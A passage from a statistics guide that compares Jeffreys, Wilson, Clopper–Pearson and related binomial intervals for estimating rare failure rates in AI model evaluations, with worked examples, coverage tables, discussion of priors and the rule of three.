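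The highest-density interval is also not invariant to a change of scale, because converting rates to log-odds changes the shape of the density. If an analyst finds the highest-density interval for the log-odds in condition B and converts its ends back to rates, the result is about 0.10% to 0.87%, which differs from the interval found directly for the rate, even though the prior and the data are the same. Equal-tailed limits convert directly from one scale to the other, since the 97.5% point of the rate is still the 97.5% point after conversion to log-odds.

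Brown and colleagues found that the highest-density version also has less satisfactory coverage than the equal-tailed one and is much harder to compute. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* reports a more mixed result. Its score is the interval's length plus a penalty that grows with how far the interval misses the true rate. With 10 to 100 trials, highest-density intervals scored better than equal-tailed ones at a true rate of 50% and worse near 0% and 100%, so the results of both papers favour equal tails for rare behaviours.

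### Why people report it as a confidence interval

Although the Jeffreys interval is built without reference to repeated experiments, it has roughly the coverage a confidence interval should have, for three separate reasons.

The first is an exact result about averages. Imagine drawing a true rate from the prior, running 1,000 trials at that rate, computing the interval, and repeating all of this many times. Among the repetitions that give 3 events, the true rates follow the posterior for 3 events, so 95% of them lie inside the interval. The same holds for every other count, and coverage averaged over the prior is therefore exactly 95%. (Strictly, this applies to the interval before anyone adjusts it for counts of 0 and n, and the adjustment adds slightly to the average.)

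The argument works for any prior, so it gives no reason to prefer Jeffreys's, and the average could hide poor coverage at particular rates. The average also gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. But when Brown and colleagues weighted all rates equally, the Jeffreys interval's average coverage was still very close to 95%, even with few trials.

The second reason concerns each limit separately. In a simpler problem, an estimate is normally distributed around the unknown value with a known standard error. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution around the estimate with the same standard error. Its 97.5% point is therefore the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors, which is exactly the ordinary one-sided 97.5% confidence limit.

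A rate doesn't fit this description, because its standard error depends on p. On the scale of the angle φ, however, the standard error is nearly constant and the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. A flat prior on φ, which is the Jeffreys prior on p, should therefore give Bayesian limits that are nearly confidence limits. Ghosh presents this as the intuition behind a theorem on *probability matching priors*, which are priors whose posterior limits have approximately the right coverage. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers established in 1963 that, for a single unknown parameter, only the Jeffreys prior achieves this to first order, meaning that the error in a one-sided limit's coverage shrinks faster than 1/√n.

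The matching theorem has to be modified for counts. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that it requires care when the data are discrete, and Brown and colleagues explain that yes-or-no data make coverage jump by amounts of order 1/√n, as large as the error the theorem removes. They therefore split the coverage error into a smooth trend and an oscillation that averages out over nearby rates. The trend disappears to first order for the Jeffreys limits but not for the Wald and Wilson limits, although the Wald and Wilson errors at the two ends largely cancel in total coverage.

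Brown and colleagues take no strong position on whether a two-sided interval should also be accurate on each side. They suggest that it may depend on whether anyone will read the limits separately. People often do in safety evaluations, because the upper limit is the one relevant to a release decision.

The matching is also guaranteed only for large samples, and 1,000 trials are too few when only 3 events are expected. At a true rate of 0.3%, the Jeffreys interval lies entirely below the true rate in 5.0% of batches and entirely above it in 3.3%, against a target of 2.5% for each. Its coverage is 91.7%, well above the Wald interval's 79.8% but short of 95%.

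### The link to the Clopper–Pearson interval

The third reason is that a well-regarded method with no prior gives almost the same limits. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit for condition B is the true rate at which the probability of 3 or fewer events would be 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 3 or more would be 2.5%. The resulting interval, 0.06% to 0.87%, is wide because each calculation includes the full probability of observing exactly 3 events in the tail.

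The *mid-P* version counts only half of that probability. Its upper limit is the rate at which

$$P(X \le 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = 3) = 2.5\%.$$

The left side is the average of P(X ≤ 2) and P(X ≤ 3). By an identity between the binomial and beta distributions, the probability of at most x events in n trials at a true rate p equals the probability that a Beta(x + 1, n − x) variable exceeds p. So P(X ≤ 3) is the upper tail of Beta(4, 997), and P(X ≤ 2) is the upper tail of Beta(3, 998). Averaging the two tails gives nearly the same result as using the upper tail of the distribution halfway between them, Beta(3.5, 997.5), which is the Jeffreys posterior. The lower limit works the same way.

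| Method, for 3 events in 1,000 trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.062% to 0.874% |
| Mid-P Clopper–Pearson | 0.076% to 0.814% |
| Jeffreys | 0.085% to 0.798% |

Brown and colleagues call the link between the Jeffreys and mid-P intervals a "clear and convincing frequentist motivation" for the Jeffreys interval. They also show that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. The link explains the good coverage better than the prior does, because someone who rejects Bayesian statistics could use the mid-P interval and get limits within 0.02 percentage points of the Jeffreys limits in condition B. The mid-P interval loses the Clopper–Pearson guarantee of at least 95% coverage at every rate because it halves the probability of the observed count, and the Jeffreys interval lacks that guarantee too.

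### Two meanings of 95%

The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval, so calling it a confidence interval blurs the distinction between a probability about the true rate and a long-run frequency. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* acknowledges this difference but, like earlier comparisons, treats credible intervals as confidence intervals.

Calling a Jeffreys interval a confidence interval is defensible if the evaluator distinguishes between two claims. The first, "Given a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.08% and 0.80%", is exactly true under the binomial model. The second, "This method's intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments", is true on average but only roughly true when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Readers can use either claim if the report names the method and the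 prior. If it gives only "95% CI", they can't tell which claim the evaluator meant, or even which formula produced the numbers.

The Bayesian statistician Seymour Geisser rejected the Jeffreys prior because it violates the likelihood principle, as *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* notes, and he preferred a uniform prior on the rate. Under this principle, two experiments with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusions. Jeffreys's rule violates it because the rule uses Fisher information, which averages over possible results, and those depend on the experiment's design.

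If the evaluator in condition B had planned to stop at the third event and reached it on trial 1,000, the likelihood would still be proportional to p³(1 − p)^997. But the Fisher information would be 3/(p²(1 − p)), which would make the Jeffreys prior the improper Beta(0, 1/2) and the interval 0.06% to 0.72% instead of 0.08% to 0.80%.

Beta(1/2, 1/2) is the Jeffreys prior only for an evaluation that fixes its number of trials in advance. A different stopping rule can give a different prior, so the evaluator's intentions can change the interval without changing the evidence. For a strict Bayesian this is a serious defect. It matters less to someone who wants coverage, because coverage also depends on which results could have occurred, so any method designed to achieve it must take the stopping rule into account.

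### Whose belief is the prior?

Hardly any evaluator believes the Jeffreys prior. It gives a failure rate above 99% the same probability as one below 1%, but someone testing a capable model on a simple word limit surely expects the lower rate. If the prior doesn't describe anyone's beliefs, the posterior doesn't either, so the 95% probability doesn't seem to be anyone's degree of belief.

Jeffreys's own answer changed over his career. Kass and Wasserman quote him as saying in 1931 that a given set of data supports only one probability for a proposition and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". By 1955 he allowed that several methods might be equally good, and that scientists could then choose one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had defined what it means to "know nothing", Jeffreys replied,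 "but who needs a definition?" On this later view, the prior is a convention, useful mainly because everyone uses the same one.

That defence suits published evaluations quite well, because readers can compare two laboratories' intervals more easily if neither laboratory has put its own expectations into them. But it doesn't show that Beta(1/2, 1/2) is the right convention, and the field hasn't agreed on one. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for language-model evaluations that uses a uniform prior by default. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues tested also used a uniform prior.

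Hariri and colleagues also suggest basing priors on evidence, such as the results of an older version of the same model. This can make estimates more precise when the two versions behave alike. But a safety evaluation often tests whether the new version has become worse, and a prior based on its predecessor's good results would pull the estimate towards the old rate. A conventional neutral prior is safer for the headline figure, and anyone with relevant earlier data can report a second analysis alongside it.

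### How much the prior matters

The extra weight near 0 and 1 is the feature most likely to worry a safety evaluator. The Jeffreys prior puts 6.4% of its probability on rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, and this might seem to tilt the result towards finding a model safe. The effect on condition B is easy to calculate:

| Prior | Posterior for condition B | 95% equal-tailed interval |
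|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 0), flat on log-odds | Beta(3, 997) | 0.06% to 0.72% |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | Beta(3.5, 997.5) | 0.08% to 0.80% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Beta(4, 998) | 0.11% to 0.87% |
| Beta(2, 2) | Beta(5, 999) | 0.16% to 1.02% |

With 3 events, replacing the Jeffreys prior with the uniform prior raises the upper limit by 0.07 percentage points. This is small compared with the interval's length of about 0.7 points and would seldom change a decision. The change is equivalent to adding half an event, so it has little effect when there are many events. In condition C, the interval is 1.30% to 3.07% with the uniform prior and 1.27% to 3.01% with the Jeffreys prior. In condition D, the two intervals agree to the first decimal place.

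Probabilities far out in the tail are more sensitive to the choice of prior. The posterior probability that the true rate in condition B exceeds 1% is 0.5% under the Jeffreys prior and 1.0% under the uniform prior. An evaluator who quotes such a probability, and not just a 95% interval, should show it under both priors.

In a comment published with Brown and colleagues' paper, Malay Ghosh wondered whether the Jeffreys prior was really needed for this problem, since any symmetric beta prior pulls the estimate towards 50% and so corrects the bad centring of the Wald interval. Beta(2, 2), which is closely related to the popular advice to add two events and two non-events, seemed to him equally good. That is reasonable for rates in the middle of the range, but in condition B, Beta(2, 2) adds two events to the three that occurred and doubles the lower limit (last row of the table).

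An old argument for the uniform prior doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Kass and Wasserman report the historian Stephen Stigler's reading of Bayes, in which Bayes assumed that every number of events from 0 to n is equally likely before the experiment. If this holds for every n, the prior on the rate must be uniform. The argument has the advantage that an evaluator can observe the number of events and so compare the assumption with results.

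Of Lee's 136 rates, each from 100 sessions, 34% were exactly zero. The expected share is about 1% under a uniform prior and 5.6% under the Jeffreys prior. Lee didn't choose the conditions at random, so the rates can't establish a general prior for behaviour rates. But they suggest that the Jeffreys prior's extra weight near 0 and 1 isn't too much for this kind of work and, if anything, is too little.

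*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* averaged the interval score over all true rates in two ways. With equal weight on every rate, the equal-tailed interval from a uniform prior scored best, followed by the Wilson interval. With more weight near 0 and 1, the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval scored best at 10 trials. The second weighting was the Jeffreys prior, so each prior's interval scored best under the weighting that matched it, as the paper acknowledges. The result therefore can't settle which prior is better, because that depends on which true rates an evaluator expects.

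Research on document search offers less circular evidence. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied how to estimate the share of relevant documents that a search has found, a problem that arises when lawyers must hand over evidence. Few of the unretrieved documents are relevant, so the number of relevant ones in a sample is often near zero. Webber compared several methods in three simulated settings, including one modelled on legal searches. The most accurate method used a relative of the beta distribution suited to finite collections, with both prior parameters set to 1/2. A uniform prior gave slightly unbalanced errors.

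## The Wilson interval compared with the Jeffreys interval

The Wilson interval needs no prior and contains every true rate that a simple test does not reject. For condition B, with 3 events in 1,000 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.10% to 0.88% and the Jeffreys interval is 0.08% to 0.80%. The two methods are about equally accurate on average. They sometimes lead to different conclusions when there are only a few events, but seldom do with 20 or more.

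### Deriving the Wilson interval

Edwin B. Wilson proposed the Wilson interval in 1927. If the true rate were p, the observed rate over n trials would have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) and would fall within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The interval contains every p for which the observed rate falls in that range.

In condition B, the Wilson interval includes a candidate rate of 0.8%, because the observed rate is only 1.8 standard errors below it. The interval excludes 0.9%, where the standard error is 0.30 percentage points and the observed rate is 2.01 standard errors below the candidate. The upper limit is therefore between 0.8% and 0.9%.

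Algebra gives the limits exactly. Write z for 1.96 and square both sides of the condition:

$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 \le \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic:

$$\left(1+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p^2-\left(2\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{n}\right)p+\hat{p}^2\le 0.$$

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots, which are the Wilson limits:

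$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For condition B, the first two terms of the numerator add up to 0.00492, the term after the ± sign is 0.00390, and the denominator is 1.00384. The limits are therefore 0.102% and 0.878%.

The centre of this interval is 0.49%, well above the observed 0.3%. In general the centre is

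$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\approx\frac{x+1.92}{n+3.84},$$

which is the rate the evaluator would have observed with 1.92 more events and 1.92 more non-events. It is also a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, and with 1,000 trials the 50% gets a weight of only 0.38%. That is enough to move the centre from 0.30% to 0.49% in condition B and from 2.00% to 2.18% in condition C. In condition D the centre stays at 50%.

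When the observed rate is below 50%, the Wilson interval extends further above it than below it, as the Jeffreys interval does, because rates closer to 50% have larger standard errors. This pull towards 50% doesn't come from assuming that middling rates are more likely.

### Limits for conditions B, C and D

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees its coverage because its tests use exact binomial probabilities. The upper limit falls below the true rate only for counts so low that their combined probability is below 2.5%. The same holds for high counts and the lower limit, so the interval misses at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

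| Method | B: 3 events in 1,000 | C: 20 events in 1,000 | D: 500 events in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.04% to 0.64% | 1.13% to 2.87% | 46.90% to 53.10% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% | 1.30% to 3.07% | 46.91% to 53.09% |
| Jeffreys | 0.08% to 0.80% | 1.27% to 3.01% | 46.90% to 53.10% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% | 1.23% to 3.07% | 46.85% to 53.15% |

In condition D, the methods' limits differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point on an interval about six points wide. In condition C, the Wilson and Jeffreys limits differ by 0.06 points or less, and, to the digits shown, the Wilson limits match those from a uniform prior. The difference between an upper limit of 3.07% and one of 3.01% would not change a decision unless the decision threshold fell between them.

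In condition B, however, the Wilson upper limit is a tenth higher than the Jeffreys limit and even slightly higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit. Suppose a developer will release the model only if the upper limit is below 1%. With 3 events, the limit is below 1% by every method in the table. With 4, the developer would release the model using the Jeffreys limit (0.95%) but not the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson limit (both 1.02%). Using the Wald limit, the developer would release it even with 5 events.

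A model whose true rate is exactly 1% should nominally pass the rule 2.5% of the time. It actually passes 6.6% of the time with the Wald interval, 2.9% with Jeffreys, and 1.0% with Wilson or Clopper–Pearson. Jeffreys comes closest to the nominal level here, and Wilson and Clopper–Pearson are stricter than the nominal level.

At the lower limit, the Wilson interval supports the stronger claim. An evaluator might want to show that the model breaks the instruction more often than once in 1,000 runs. With 3 events, the Wilson lower limit is 0.102%, which supports the claim, while the Jeffreys limit of 0.085% does not. But if the true rate were exactly 0.1%, a batch would contain 3 or more events 8.0% of the time, so the Wilson interval would support this false claim about three times as often as the nominal 2.5%. The Jeffreys interval supports the claim only with 4 or more events, which would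 occur 1.9% of the time.

### Coverage with 1,000 trials

Brown and colleagues calculated each method's minimum coverage as the number of trials grows without limit, for true rates that give at least a certain number of both expected events and expected non-events. For the Wilson interval, the minimum is 92.0% when that number is 1, 93.6% when it is 5, and 93.8% when it is 10. Coverage can fall further when the expected number of events is below about one.

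The Wald interval's minimum coverage is lower, at 87.0% with at least 5 expected events and 90.5% with at least 10. The paper's figure of 86.0% for at least 1 expected event is too high, because Wald coverage with exactly 1 expected event is about 63%.

Exact binomial calculations for 1,000 trials give the following coverage:

| True rate | Expected events | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
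| 0.1% | 1 | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 96.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 96.2% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 10 | 96.4% | 94.5% | 97.6% |
| 2% | 20 | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 95.4% |

Neither the Wilson nor the Jeffreys interval is better at every rate. At a true rate of 0.3%, the Wilson interval has good coverage and the Jeffreys interval's coverage is too low, while at 0.1% the reverse is true. Coverage jumps as the true rate passes each interval limit, so a table with other rates would look somewhat different. Over all true rates with at least 1 expected event in 1,000 trials, the lowest coverage is about 92% for Wilson and 90.5% for Jeffreys. The Jeffreys minimum occurs just above a true rate of 0.25%, the interval's upper limit for a count of zero.

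Averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals both have coverage very close to 95%. With 20 trials, Webber reports average coverage of 95.3% for Wilson, 95.1% for Jeffreys, 97.7% for Clopper–Pearson and 85.1% for Wald. Brown and colleagues also found the Jeffreys average slightly closer to 95%. These averages weight all true rates equally, but someone measuring rare failures cares mostly about rates near 0%.

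### Length, and the advice from 2001

Brown and colleagues also compared *expected length*, the average length over all the counts that might occur at a given true rate. With 25 trials and a true rate between 21% and 79%, the Wilson interval is the shortest of the four they compared. The Jeffreys interval is the shortest from about 13% to 21% and from 79% to 87%. Nearer 0% and 100%, only the Wald interval is shorter than the Jeffreys interval. Averaged over all rates, the Jeffreys interval is slightly shorter than the Wilson interval, but they consider the difference irrelevant in practice.

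For 40 trials or fewer, "Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, "depending on taste". For more than 40, it finds the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals comparable and recommends Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest to present. The Agresti–Coull interval takes the Wilson centre, treats it as the observed rate in n + 3.84 trials, and applies the Wald formula.

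Even with 1,000 trials, the Agresti–Coull interval is the wrong choice for rare behaviours. In condition B it runs from 0.06% to 0.92%, which makes it longer than the Clopper–Pearson interval without giving the same guarantee. Brown and colleagues note that its coverage is quite conservative when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. For larger samples, they base their advice primarily on how easy an interval is to describe and calculate. In the discussion published with their paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, who devised the interval, say they prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice and keep their own for elementary teaching.

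### Simulations of AI evaluations

The 2001 comparison covered proportions in general. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, by Ian Arawjo, tested interval methods in simulations meant to resemble AI evaluations. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods automatically, and Arawjo used the simulations to choose its defaults.

For yes-or-no data, Arawjo used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 percentage points of either end of the range. He generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size, with up to 100 observations per data set. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the rate on the full benchmark as the true rate.

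| Method | Average coverage, simulated data | Lowest coverage, simulated data | Interval score, simulated data | Interval score, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.244 | 0.285 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.239 | 0.289 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.248 | 0.294 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.441 | 0.431 |

The interval score combines an interval's length with a penalty for missing the true rate, and lower scores are better. The Jeffreys interval scored about 2% better than the Wilson interval on simulated data and about 1% worse on real data, which is close to a tie. In both cases, the Jeffreys intervals were shorter on average but had a larger penalty.

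The toolkit uses the Wilson interval by default. Arawjo says he chose it over the Jeffreys interval for consistency rather than performance, because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and he prefers a frequentist method. This is a little odd, since the same toolkit uses a Bayesian interval by default for paired comparisons of rating-scale scores. The Wilson interval's higher minimum coverage would have been a better reason to choose it.

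Arawjo reports that the recommendation remained reasonable in internal tests with more than 100 observations, and the toolkit applies it at any sample size. But the averages above don't describe results at 1,000 trials. At the lowest true rate in the simulations, 2%, the expected number of events is 2 in 100 trials but 20 in 1,000. With 1,000 trials at the same 12 rates, every method but Wald would have coverage within a percentage point or two of the intended level, and even Wald would do fairly well. The intervals would also be far shorter.

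The worst cases carry over to larger numbers of trials, but at lower true rates, because they depend on the expected number of events. One of the simulated combinations, a true rate of 5% with 50 trials, has 2.5 expected events. An exact calculation for this combination gives a coverage of 88.5% for the Jeffreys interval and 96.2% for the Wilson interval. With 1,000 trials, a true rate just above 0.25% gives about the same expected number of events, and the Jeffreys coverage there is the 90.5% minimum.

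### Separate errors at each limit

The total coverage doesn't show which way an interval misses. With 1,000 trials, the errors divide as follows, and the target for each column is 2.5%:

| True rate | Above the Wilson upper limit | Above the Jeffreys upper limit | Below the Wilson lower limit | Below the Jeffreys lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
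| 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

For rare behaviours, the Wilson interval sits too high. Its upper limit is almost never below the true rate, but its lower limit is above the true rate more often than it should be. On average over true rates between 0.3% and 1%, the true rate exceeds the Wilson upper limit in 1.1% of batches and the Jeffreys upper limit in 2.7%. The Jeffreys upper limit is therefore close to its target error rate on average, although at particular true rates its error rate can be twice the target or more.

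This matters most to an evaluator who reports only one limit, such as "we are 95% confident that the rate is below this value". The Jeffreys upper limit is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it, which is 0.70% for condition B. The Wilson formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96 gives 0.75%, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.77%.

Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten methods for one-sided limits, mainly with 30 trials. They found that the Wilson limits are systematically biased: the lower limits have too little coverage at low rates and too much at high rates, and the upper limits do the reverse. The Jeffreys limits don't have this bias, and Liu and Kott count them among the good methods for true rates between 20% and 80%. Webber cites their study in favour of the Jeffreys interval.

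But they found large drops in the coverage of the Jeffreys limits near 0% and 100%. For rates below 20% or above 80%, they preferred the mid-P limits and two methods that correct explicitly for the skewness of the binomial distribution. The 5.0% error at a true rate of 0.3% is an example of such a drop, and comes entirely from batches with no events, for which the unadjusted Jeffreys upper limit is 0.25%.

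So the usual argument for the Jeffreys interval, that its two tails are better balanced, is right on average but not at every rate. Jeffreys is the better choice for an evaluator who wants an upper limit whose error is near the stated 2.5% over a range of plausible rates. Wilson gives more protection to someone who mainly wants to avoid understating a failure rate. That protection comes from Wilson's pull towards 50%, which is a disadvantage for anyone trying to show that a rare failure exceeds some threshold.

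### When the evaluator needs a guarantee

Some statisticians think that an interval's coverage should never fall below the stated level, even if its average coverage is good. George Casella, commenting on the paper by Brown and colleagues, objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta compared the choice of interval to hiring a fortune teller, and argued that one whose record exceeds expectations is surely better than one who can't live up to the claims.

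Brown and colleagues replied that statistical models are seldom more than approximately true, so in most applications a stated 95% already means "close to 95%". They granted that the binomial model is sometimes an exception and holds very precisely. In AI evaluations it is often inexact, because scoring errors and near-duplicate prompts can push coverage further from 95% than the choice between these intervals does, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee doesn't protect against either problem.

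The guarantee also makes the interval longer. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, measures the extra expected length and the number of extra trials needed to offset it. In the invented example, each Clopper–Pearson limit lies about half an event further out than the Jeffreys limit, which adds about one event to the length, or 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 trials. This lengthens the interval by 1.6% in condition D, 6% in condition C and 14% in condition B. To match the Jeffreys length, an evaluator would need about 3% more trials in condition D and 11% more in condition C.

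That is a modest drawback if a contract or a regulator requires at least 95% coverage at every rate. Even then, Casella, Corcoran and Mehta all recommend a more efficient interval than Clopper–Pearson, which keeps the guarantee but lets the two tails have unequal error. Corcoran and Mehta found that, with 25 trials, it is shorter on average than the Wilson interval for true rates below 10% or above 90%. Brown and colleagues replied that it can be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson interval at other rates. Unequal tails are also awkward for a safety evaluation, because readers will assume that the upper limit alone has a 2.5% error rate.

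Everyone else might choose based on convenience. The Wilson interval has a closed formula that fits in one spreadsheet cell, and a reader can explain every step without mentioning a prior. The formula matters less with statistical software, because the statsmodels function that computes the Jeffreys interval also computes the Wilson interval (`method="wilson"`) and the Clopper–Pearson interval (`method="beta"`).

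### What recent studies report

Several behavioural studies from 2026 report Wilson intervals, and those that explain the choice cite the faults of the Wald interval. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse biological research prompts, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are near 0 or 1, where the Wald interval has far too little coverage. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when models intervene to protect someone, uses them for a similar reason, since many of its rates are at or near 0 or 1. It has only 30 runs for each combination of model and condition. The paper adds that its intervals describe chance variation within one combination and don't support conclusions about other scenarios, because it tested only one story.

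These are good reasons to avoid the Wald interval, but they would justify the Jeffreys interval just as well.

Other studies use the Wilson interval only when their main method fails. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tests robot-control models from 200 starting positions per condition and computes most of its intervals with a bootstrap. When a count is 0 or 200, every resampled data set is identical and the bootstrap interval has zero width, so the paper reports a Wilson interval instead. Bootstrap intervals for counts near 0 or 200 can still be too narrow. For 1 event in 200 independent trials, an ordinary bootstrap gives an upper limit of 1.5%, while the Wilson limit is 2.8%.

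*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for rates pooled over 30,000 to 1.8 million trials. With that many trials, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are almost identical unless the event occurred only a handful of times.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is also still used. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which uses a model to extract facts from police crash reports, gives Clopper–Pearson intervals for its prevalences and confirmation rates, though these measure crashes rather than model behaviour.

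A brief search found no behavioural evaluation that reports Jeffreys intervals, either with about 1,000 trials per condition or with fewer. Some may exist, but the Wilson interval seems to be more common. Two published results with Wilson intervals, both from smaller samples, show what the Jeffreys interval would have changed. *Not the Same Protector* reports a behaviour that occurred once in 30 runs, and Lee's study of assistants that claim abilities they lack reports a count of 10 in 100 sessions.

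| Method | 1 event in 30 runs | 10 events in 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 9.8% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Wilson (as published) | 0.6% to 16.7% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0.4% to 14.5% | 5.3% to 17.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 17.2% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

With 10 events, switching from Wilson to Jeffreys moves the limits by less than half a percentage point. With a single event, it lowers the upper limit by more than two points, although both intervals are too wide to conclude much more than that the behaviour is probably not common. Readers can redo this calculation only if they can recover the number of events and trials. Lee makes this easy by listing the interval for each count in the main results. Every condition has 100 sessions, so the interval depends only on the count.

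## What 0 or 1,000 events in 1,000 trials shows

In condition A, the model never broke its instruction in 1,000 trials. The true rate could still be above zero, and the methods disagree noticeably about how far above:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 events | 95% interval for 1,000 events | Chance of 0 events if the true rate is at the upper limit for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% | 100% |
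| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.251% | 99.749% to 100% | 8.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.368% | 99.632% to 100% | 2.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.383% | 99.617% to 100% | 2.2% |

The intervals for 1,000 events mirror those for none. If a model breaks no instructions in 1,000 trials, an evaluator who counts obeyed instructions instead gets 1,000 events, and each limit becomes 100% minus the old one.

Bowyer and colleagues show zero-width Wald intervals in real data from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, where a model can easily get every question right or every question wrong.

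### The rule of three

If the true rate is p, the probability of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the rate that makes this probability 2.5%, which gives the formula 1 − 0.025^(1/n), as Thulin notes. For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.368%.

An evaluator who wants only an upper limit, and accepts a 5% risk that the true rate exceeds it, solves a slightly different equation:

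$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996.$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. For 1,000 trials it gives 0.3%, and the exact limit is 0.299%.

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They limit its use to samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact version to AI safety tests. If there are no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the upper limit is 0.57%. If there are none in 2,100, it is 0.14%.

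Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n, a one-sided limit, the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", so readers may confuse it with the two-sided limit of about 3.7/n. An evaluator who uses the smaller limit when the count is zero and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval for every other count loses the guarantee of 95% coverage, even though the lower limit for a zero count is 0 and can't be wrong. At a true rate just above 0.299%, 5% of batches have no events and another 1.2% have so many that the interval starts too high, so coverage is about 94%. The one-sided limit is valid if the evaluator decides to report one before seeing the data.

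The same equation can serve as a stopping rule. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule for declaring a rate "practically zero" after enough consecutive trials without an event, which is 299 trials for a tolerance of 1%. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.5% passes 22% of the time, which is acceptable because its rate is below the tolerance. Passing therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

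### Why the limits differ so much at 1,000 trials

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits are about 1.5 times the Jeffreys limit, and more trials would not change that ratio. Each limit is roughly a fixed number of expected events divided by n: 2.51 for Jeffreys, 3.69 for Clopper–Pearson and 3.84 for Wilson. With no events in 10,000 trials, all three limits would be about a tenth as large. In condition D, however, the choice of method hardly matters.

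The Wilson number comes from applying a bell curve to a count that can't go below zero. Zero events is 1.96 standard errors below the expected count when that count equals 1.96 times its own square root, which happens at 1.96², or 3.84. The result is close to the exact answer mostly by luck.

The Jeffreys limit is lower because of its prior. With no events, the likelihood is highest at a rate of zero and falls as the rate rises, so the posterior depends heavily on how much weight the prior gives to very small rates. A uniform prior gives an upper limit of 0.37%, almost the same as Clopper–Pearson. Beta(1/4, 1/4) gives 0.17% and Beta(2, 2) gives 0.55%. Beta(0, 0) gives no interval because its posterior is improper. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with the uniform one raises the upper limit by almost half here, compared with about a tenth in condition B.

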